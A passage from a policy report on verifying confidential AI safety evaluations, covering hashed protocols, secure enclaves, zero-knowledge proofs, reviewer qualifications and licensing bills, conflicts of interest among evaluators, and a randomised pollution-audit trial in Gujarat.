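A developer can still cheat by publishing hashes of several protocols and revealing only the one that gave the best result. This would be easier to spot if a public log listed every hash with the name of its evaluation. A developer can also run the test privately before publishing the hash. That is harder to prevent, though publishing the hash before the model finishes training would help.

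South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a developer could also use a hashed private benchmark to show improvement from one model to the next. They concede that a score on a secret test means nothing on its own.

### Certifying the run with protected hardware

A matching hash does not show that the developer ran the file, but some processors can supply that evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to derive a signing key that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip sets up a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts that area's memory. It hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Engineers call this signed report a remote attestation. It is evidence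 that particular code ran on a genuine chip and, unlike a reviewer's attestation, contains no judgement.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this basis. The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's signed report, then encrypt the test and the model so that only that enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single aggregate result. It also signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, which is added to a public log. Users can later check whether they are using the tested version by comparing their model's hash with the one in the log.

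The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Its enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It handled 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, against 202 on a GPU. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave.)

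The team also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, mainly because of the compression and a shorter context. A gap that large would make a rerun nearly useless as a check on a score of 41% when the threshold is 50%.

Newer GPUs have protection built in, and it now slows models much less. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protection reduced throughput by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another; the larger model had about 30 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four newer GPUs and found a slowdown of only about 1.5%, though it reached 30–40% when the software was poorly configured. Asad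 and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed and did not test whether the protection holds. Still, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave for a model that fits on one machine.

### Google's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

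The software came from the non-profit OpenMined. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. An earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's institute used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

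Each side in such a test may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose an approved list of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. Either side may then hide parts of its code, as long as a software check confirms that those parts use only approved operations.

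The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's model depended on proprietary code that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted being unable to inspect all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the hardware report, so Google supplied part of the check on itself as well as the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all these limits and say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

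Even a better version would require some trust, because an enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes commercial enclaves as essentially collaborations between the two.

Ordinary mistakes are probably the more common danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that Meta built for WhatsApp. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the software. A malicious insider could have used those files to load hostile code, and the signed report would still have looked normal.

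Google's pilot mainly served to hide AVERI's questions from Google. A rerun of a withheld test doesn't need this protection, because the developer wrote the questions. The reviewer needs evidence that the named model and code produced the score, and an enclave can provide it without the weights leaving the developer's control.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and translates the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is right. For each answer, the developer generates a short proof that weights matching the hash produce that answer to that question. Another proof can show that the results were added up correctly, so that the developer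 reveals only the final score.

South and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on several small models. The largest transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots, had 250,000 parameters. Each proof took about 46 minutes to generate and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. A language model's output requires a separate proof for every token, so at that rate a 500-token answer would take 16 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work.

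The computing resources required rise roughly in proportion to the number of operations, and the model that Asad and Grunseid ran in protected hardware has about 900,000 times as many parameters. Proof methods have improved since 2024, but Charnock and colleagues still judged in January 2026 that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could use them reliably at scale. Google's pilot has since made that judgement less convincing for enclaves.

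A mathematical proof also cannot verify a human grader's marks. If a biologist grades the transcripts, the proof can cover only the model's answers and the final sum. An AI grader would need separate proofs.

### Rerunning the 200 tasks

For the hypothetical 200-task biology test, the most practical arrangement in 2026 uses very little of this technology. The developer publishes a padded hash of the protocol, including the 50% threshold, before it tests the model, and keeps an exact copy of the model. The reviewer then checks the hash, runs the tasks and reads the transcripts, all on the premises.

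The reviewer can calculate how close the new score should be to the original 41%. If the scores differ only by chance, two runs of the same 200 tasks, with ten fresh attempts at each, should come within about three percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A rerun at 47% would mean that something had changed, perhaps the model, a setting or the grading. Making only two attempts per task would cut the computing by four fifths but widen the margin to about five points, which is still narrow enough to tell 41% from 50%.

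An enclave would add evidence that the named model took the test. If each of the 2,000 attempts used 5,000 tokens, the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues would take about 63 days and cost $580 to run its small model, compared with 14 hours and $12 on their GPU. On a recent GPU with built-in protection, the run should be slower by between a few per cent and a fifth.

None of this would correct a mistake in the protocol. Suppose the 41% is too low because the scoring software counts refusals as failures. A faithful rerun would count them the same way and produce a score near 41% again. The hash would still match because the developer has not changed the faulty rule, and the enclave would still sign its report because the faulty code is the code that ran. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would also be valid. South and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a verified evaluation is "only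 as useful as the evaluation itself".

The reviewer's chance of noticing the miscount depends on what it is allowed to read. A reviewer working on the premises could open a few dozen transcripts and see the refusals almost at once. AVERI could have done the same in Google's pilot, because its staff decrypted and graded the model's outputs themselves. But if an enclave releases only the total, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the reviewer has excellent evidence that the protocol produces 41% but can't see that it miscounts.

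## Who may review, and who decides?

Reading the transcripts helps only if the reader can recognise a bad grade. In the 200-task biology test, an experienced evaluator would notice that the software was counting refusals as failures, but probably only a laboratory biologist would notice a wrong answer key. Both would be reading material that might help someone make a pathogen, so the developer must be able to trust them with it. The public will never see that material, so it needs some reason to believe what the reviewers report. A good reviewer is therefore competent, trustworthy and credible to the public, and few organisations are all three.

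### Competence

Nobody issues a recognised qualification for this work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad noted the lack of clear frameworks for telling which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* suggests that little has changed. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, interviewed people who assess AI products for businesses. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said he felt bad for clients, who can read impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether the people behind them have ever done the job. Large companies mostly turn to one of a few evaluators they already know.

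The guide by NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, is the closest thing to a syllabus for reviewers. Under it, an outside evaluator should define exactly what a test is meant to measure, read test items by hand where possible, compare an automated grader with human graders on a representative sample, and record every change to the prompts and its effect on the results. But the guide covers only automated tests. It leaves out how to interpret results and any assessment that needs subject experts, so someone who had mastered it could still misread a virology rubric.

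In practice, developers judge a reviewer's competence from published work and reputation. An accrediting body could test it directly by giving each applicant a mock evaluation with ten planted faults and publishing how many the applicant found. Writing new faults for every round would take a lot of work, but the test would measure the skill that a methodology review depends on.

### Trustworthiness, and METR's six levels

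METR has published an outline, accurate as of February 2026, of how it protects what developers show it. Its policy sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as access to models. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing.

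METR keeps unreleased models at the most restricted level. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or read its output, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. More of METR's staff can see its own tasks and methods, much of which it eventually publishes.

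METR also runs background and reference checks before hiring, then trains each recruit one-to-one, with live mock questioning. Its policy lists ways staff could easily reveal confidential information by accident. A calendar entry might appear on the display outside a meeting room, or a bet on a public forecasting site might reveal inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model reveals information, because listeners can work out by elimination which models it does have. Staff log slips and near-misses.

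METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside accounting firm found its security controls suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report is harder to get because the assessor tests whether the controls worked over several months. METR has published only excerpts of its confidentiality policy, so readers have to rely partly on the firm's judgment of its security, much as they rely on a reviewer's judgment of a withheld evaluation method.

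The silos also mean that if only four people may see an evaluation, the rest of the organisation can't catch their mistakes. Most of these measures protect secrets about models and companies. A developer with biology tasks too dangerous to send out can keep the reviewers on its own premises and forbid them to take notes, so that it has to trust them only with what they can remember.

### Standing

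A certificate can't make the public believe a reviewer, but people are more likely to believe one if someone other than the developer chose it, if it has no stake in the answer, and if it has disagreed with a developer before. METR gained some standing by disagreeing with Anthropic in 2026, when it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A government institute gets its standing from an elected government, which gives people who distrust that government little reason to trust the institute.

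Technical skill also gives a reviewer no special authority over how much risk a country should accept. This could become a practical problem under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill would have outside reviewers assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh. A virologist can tell whether the 41% score is right, but whether faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of a pandemic is a political question. A reviewer who answers it will lose the trust of everyone who disagrees with the answer.

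### Who could do the work

Specialist non-profits such as METR and SecureBio have the best record so far, but there are very few of them. METR reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests, Anthropic's sabotage report and the Hugging Face break-in, and it now has staff working inside both developers. Anything this one team misses could therefore affect most of what the public knows about confidential evaluations. Non-profits also have no legal power to demand access, so a developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

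Commercial testers have more varied experience, though much of it is with ordinary business products. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gave Fathom the examples of an AI agent that handles disputed insurance claims and an assistant that helps drivers navigate. She also said that "a hundred percent of the time" she works out with the client what counts as good. This makes sense when a business wants to know whether a product suits its needs, but it is awkward in a safety review because the client would help set its own pass mark.

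Accounting and certification firms know how to gather evidence, stay independent of a client and stand behind a signed opinion. There are also many of them, and Fathom puts the global market for testing, inspection and certification at more than $400 billion. But they mostly lack knowledge of how AI systems fail. A conventional auditor could confirm that the developer ran all 2,000 attempts and kept the logs without realising that better prompts would have raised the score.

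Government institutes can employ people with security clearances and don't need developers' fees, so they are the natural reviewers for tasks that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is less secure than its role suggests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel approved a bill in June to put the centre into law, so no statute protected it at the time. An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to create a framework for frontier models before their release, but ML Strategies, a consultancy, describes the framework as voluntary. Brundage and colleagues advise against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

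Academics bring subject knowledge and a tradition of publishing what they find. OpenAI used one, Daniel Kang, in its review of the gpt-oss tests. But few university departments have security comparable to METR's, and a lecturer with a full teaching load will struggle to finish a review in one week, the time that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Academics who test models without an invitation also face legal risk, and several speakers at the workshop that Stanford HAI describes called for laws to protect them.

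A rival developer might be the most competent reviewer, since it has the engineers, the computing power and long experience with elicitation. But it also has an interest in its competitor's secrets and reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025. Each used its own tests, so neither had to show the other a withheld method.

A mixed team is the obvious choice. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks all the necessary skills, and the FRONTIER Act would allow subcontracting as long as the lead reviewer stays responsible for the whole assessment. For the 200-task test, a team might need only a virologist, an evaluation engineer and an experienced auditor to run the review and sign the attestation.

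### The developer usually chooses

Developers have nearly always picked their own reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, given the work of government institutes, but it is accurate for every methodology review described so far in this report.

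European law contains two different approaches. The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies may choose whether to sign it. The code lets developers choose their outside evaluators but sets criteria for them. An evaluator must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test conditions.

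The code exempts a developer from outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been assessed. The second is when the developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The developer initially decides for itself whether either exemption applies, which gives it a reason to read "qualified" strictly. Because the field has so few reviewers, a demanding standard for who may review can result in no review.

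Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes the choice away from the company. It concerns researchers who want data from very large online platforms and search engines, rather than AI evaluations, but the problem is similar. A national regulator decides who becomes a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. (The Act's yearly compliance audits are different, because there the platform hires the auditor.)

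This procedure would suit withheld evaluations quite well. The regulator checks trustworthiness, the developer can still try to protect a real secret, and the public knows that the developer did not handpick the reviewer. It would need a stronger check on competence, since someone can hold a university post without being able to find a fault in a grading script. It would also have to admit organisations such as METR, which might not fit a definition of research organisation written for universities.

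American states have mostly left outside review to the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the laws in California and New York rely on developers' own disclosures, while the newer Illinois law adds independent verification. California's law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it sets no qualifications for those third parties.

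| Law or proposal | Outside review | Who chooses the reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expected, with exemptions | Developer, within set criteria | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Research access to platform data | National regulator | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure only | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Developer | Signed in late 2025, since amended |
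| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | Developer | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | Developer, from a licensed pool for the ongoing assessment | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Assessment by registered evaluators | No licence needed | Leaked in October 2026, under revision |

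Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois audit applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit is about compliance, so an auditor could correctly find that a developer had run every evaluation it promised without asking whether any of them was well designed.

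### Should reviewers need a licence?

In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to whether the government should approve reviewers before they start. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

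An applicant for a licence would submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, explain how it would keep them up to date, and list the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The department could grant the licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

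The grounds for revocation are unusually strict. A reviewer would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose it if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level of risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives reviewers a strong reason to review models thoroughly, and a weaker one to recommend every precaution they can think of. It may also deter small non-profits, since one missed fault could close the organisation.

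Anthropic's draft is far more permissive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, as long as the amount did not depend on their findings. An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

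Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. METR is some evidence against this, since it has published uncomfortable findings without a licence. But companies have invited METR voluntarily, presumably because they wanted a review that people would believe. Once the law compels every large developer to hire a reviewer, some will want only the certificate. Readers can't easily tell a careful review of a secret method from a lazy one, so a cheap reviewer would lose little by being lazy. Bullock's prediction therefore seems more likely to hold under a mandate than experience so far suggests.

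Licences also raise reasonable concerns. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, so the government would be licensing people to apply unsettled methods. Licensing also gives officials power over who may criticise or clear a developer. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted. Such a company might reasonably fear that the department would license only reviewers it liked. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels would only advise the official in charge, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* adds that the bill creates this official's post in a single line of its definitions.

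Licensing would also be slow. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until the end of June to write its rules. If it granted the first licence six months later, to a reviewer who could take a client, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. The bill partly covers this gap with a separate yearly audit, which would start within a year of enactment and apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The two bills therefore differ less than the dispute suggests for developers too small to need a licensed reviewer.

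Registration alone shows the public only that a reviewer exists. On balance, a light licence seems better than none, provided it tests whether reviewers can find faults and doesn't prescribe one method.

Neither bill is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has an important supporter in OpenAI (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft's language on overriding state laws and has suggested that future proposals will address some other complaints, but it has not committed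 to licensing. Both texts would override the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so either could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### An overseer for the reviewers

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping day-to-day decisions further from politicians. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities, so a firm might qualify to audit a developer's security but not its biology tests. This suits the work better than a single licence because hardly anyone is competent across the whole field. Several of the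 paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would seek accreditation and would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A body that pays for reviews can also decide who carries them out. Under accreditation alone, or under the FRONTIER Act's licence, the developer can still choose the most agreeable reviewer on the approved list. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing reviewers this way.

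In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's leaked draft in one respect by calling for legislation that would place evaluators inside the laboratories. He also called for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. The developer's power to choose its evaluator would matter more under such a law, because the two would work side by side for months.

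Developers can give up some of that power without waiting for Congress to act. A developer could publish the qualifications it requires, accept every applicant that meets them, and let a government institute or a university pick the reviewer for each evaluation. The developer would keep the right to object for stated security reasons, much as platforms do under Article 40.

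## How independent must a reviewer be?

Even if a university, rather than the developer, picked the reviewer for the 200-task biology test, the reviewer might still own shares in the developer or hope to work there next year. Accountants face this problem with every company they audit, and their international code of ethics, from the standards board IESBA, distinguishes two kinds of independence.

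Independence of mind means that a reviewer can reach a conclusion without outside influences distorting its judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the reviewer's judgment had been distorted. When the reviewer is an accountant, this imagined outsider need not be one, but knows every relevant fact that the accountant knew or should have known.

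A virologist who owns shares in the developer may grade every transcript honestly, in which case she has independence of mind but not in appearance. A colleague with no ties to the developer may defer to its engineers because he admires them. Nobody can observe a state of mind, so most rules deal with circumstances. Those circumstances matter more than usual when the method is withheld, because outsiders can't catch a biased reviewer by repeating the work, and the reviewer's ties to the developer are among the few things they can check.

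### Five threats to independence

The accountants' code names five threats, all of which can arise in AI evaluation:

- Self-interest is the risk that a financial or other stake will sway the reviewer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may hold shares that they can't sell for some time.
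- Self-review is the risk that people will go easy on their own earlier work. OpenAI fixed its troubleshooting test, ProtocolQA, after METR urged it to check the test's robustness. If OpenAI then asked METR to attest that the test was sound, METR would be judging the results of its own advice.
- Advocacy is the risk that a reviewer will promote a client's position until it loses its objectivity. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, gives the example of an audit firm that a client has retained to help defend it in court. An AI reviewer would be in the same position if a developer also paid it to persuade legislators that its models were safe.
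- Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship will make a reviewer too sympathetic. Apollo Research's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and it would be odd if they didn't come to like some of the people there.
- Intimidation is the risk that real or perceived pressure will deter a reviewer from acting objectively. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The developer may not have to threaten anyone, because a reviewer can guess what a harsh report might cost it.

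An accountant who finds a serious threat to their independence must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard or turn down the work. A common safeguard is to have a second, impartial accountant check the file. For some threats no safeguard is enough. IFAC's example is a financial interest in an audit client, which the standards forbid.

### The rules that AI evaluators have adopted

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it follows AEF-1 on access, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparency and the protection of sensitive information.

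The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter terms for evaluators who work inside companies. Under these terms, no frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with these companies and take no reward that depends on its findings. The limit on other business addresses a familiar failure in accounting. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

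Evaluators disagree most about ordinary fees. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has taken no money from AI companies. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry whose members earn a living from it.

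The table compares the Forum's letter, accounts of AEF-1 by its users and critics, and the three organisations' public summaries of their policies. A dash means these sources give no rule on that subject, though an organisation's full policy may contain one.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | SecureBio | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | No ban on fees for the evaluation itself | Costs only, for some engagements | None | Fair market value |
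| Pay contingent on results | Banned | Banned | Takes no company money | Banned |
| Free model usage | — | — | Accepts a significant amount | — |
| Equity and control | No ownership or governance by frontier companies | No organisational or financial control by developers | — | Staff with a financial interest step aside |
| Gifts and grants | Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | — | No gifts from employees of frontier companies | No separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
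| Staff movement | An employment check, with gaps | — | — | — |
| Disclosure | Disclose and mitigate conflicts | Funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, and other relevant conflicts | Any conflict it could not mitigate, in the report concerned | — |

The ban on pay that depends on the result is the easiest rule to agree on, but also the easiest to satisfy without becoming independent. If a developer hires Apollo again after a mild report but not after a severe one, Apollo's income depends on its findings even if no contract mentions them. METR avoids this problem as far as fees go, but it accepts free tokens (model usage that customers normally pay for) and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens it uses for general research are hard to distinguish from a grant.

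METR's rule on gifts is stricter than some others in the field. The Decoder reports that AVERI, the auditing non-profit that took part in Google's double-blind pilot, has accepted donations from industry insiders. Refusing gifts from AI company employees makes sense for an organisation that publishes verdicts on those companies. But the rule, as METR summarises it, doesn't cover former employees who kept their shares. METR names many of its funders, among them individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, but its list doesn't include their investments.

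### The gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

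Bak-Coleman illustrates such conflicts of interest with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left. Their father is the company's main investor, and his charity funds the evaluation organisation where the son works. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. Few people will have all these conflicts at once, but each is ordinary in a field whose experts often trained at the companies they now examine.

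The September letter would close the gap on competitor control, at least for evaluators inside frontier companies. Pending job offers would be almost as easy to deal with. A reviewer could agree not to discuss employment with the developer until the attestation is published, and to leave the review team if the developer raises the subject anyway.

Donors are a harder case. A foundation that owns AI shares might lose money from a damaging report, but it is further from the work than a paying client and may have donated because it fears the technology. Disclosing such ties seems enough, provided evaluators do it. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports it examined left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Evaluators could add these in a paragraph without revealing dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen.

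### Why refusing payment does not end dependence

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. METR, for example, cannot get an unreleased model or a company's internal records anywhere else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the company controls the terms of the work whether it pays evaluators or merely invites them.

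METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with AI companies affect its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgments. For instance, it let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for objecting to the redactions they wanted, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

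METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices are easy to defend, since any careful editor cuts a weak claim. But readers can't tell whether METR would have cut an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer downside, because a customer or regulator may well want to know which company is the least careful.

This pressure is strong because there are so few developers. A large accounting firm can lose one of its hundreds of clients, but only four companies took part in METR's exercise. METR also needs them again, as it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

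Recent events suggest that the developers' power has limits. OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded assessor after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. A company that has publicly promised to admit independent evaluators would look bad if it expelled the best-known one after a critical report. But METR would lose more, because it needs the access for its work, while the developer would suffer some embarrassment and could invite another evaluator. METR's own account also shows that a developer can benefit from this imbalance without withdrawing anything, since METR made its allowances in advance.

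### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on the independence of AI reviewers. The best evidence about independence in general comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed how industrial plants got their pollution auditors, and they describe the trial in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

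Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

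The plants still chose and paid their auditors, and almost everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $510 at the time, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers divided 473 plants in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, at random. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system while 233 had a new one:

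- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover a full audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within days. Auditors knew this might happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers ranked the auditors in three groups and paid them 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees.

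The independent teams also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could measure how much its auditors misreported. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research centre behind the trial, reports that 29% of audit reports under the old system falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), the auditors reported 7% of plants in violation when 59% were. They put nearly three quarters of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range.

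Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so some misreporting continued. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, using the same auditors, training and equipment. J-PAL reports that these firms were more truthful at plants to which the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had chosen and paid them. This is the most useful result for AI, because it rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people.

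Gujarat's regulator accepted the findings. The state's revised audit scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which funded the study.

### How far the result applies to AI

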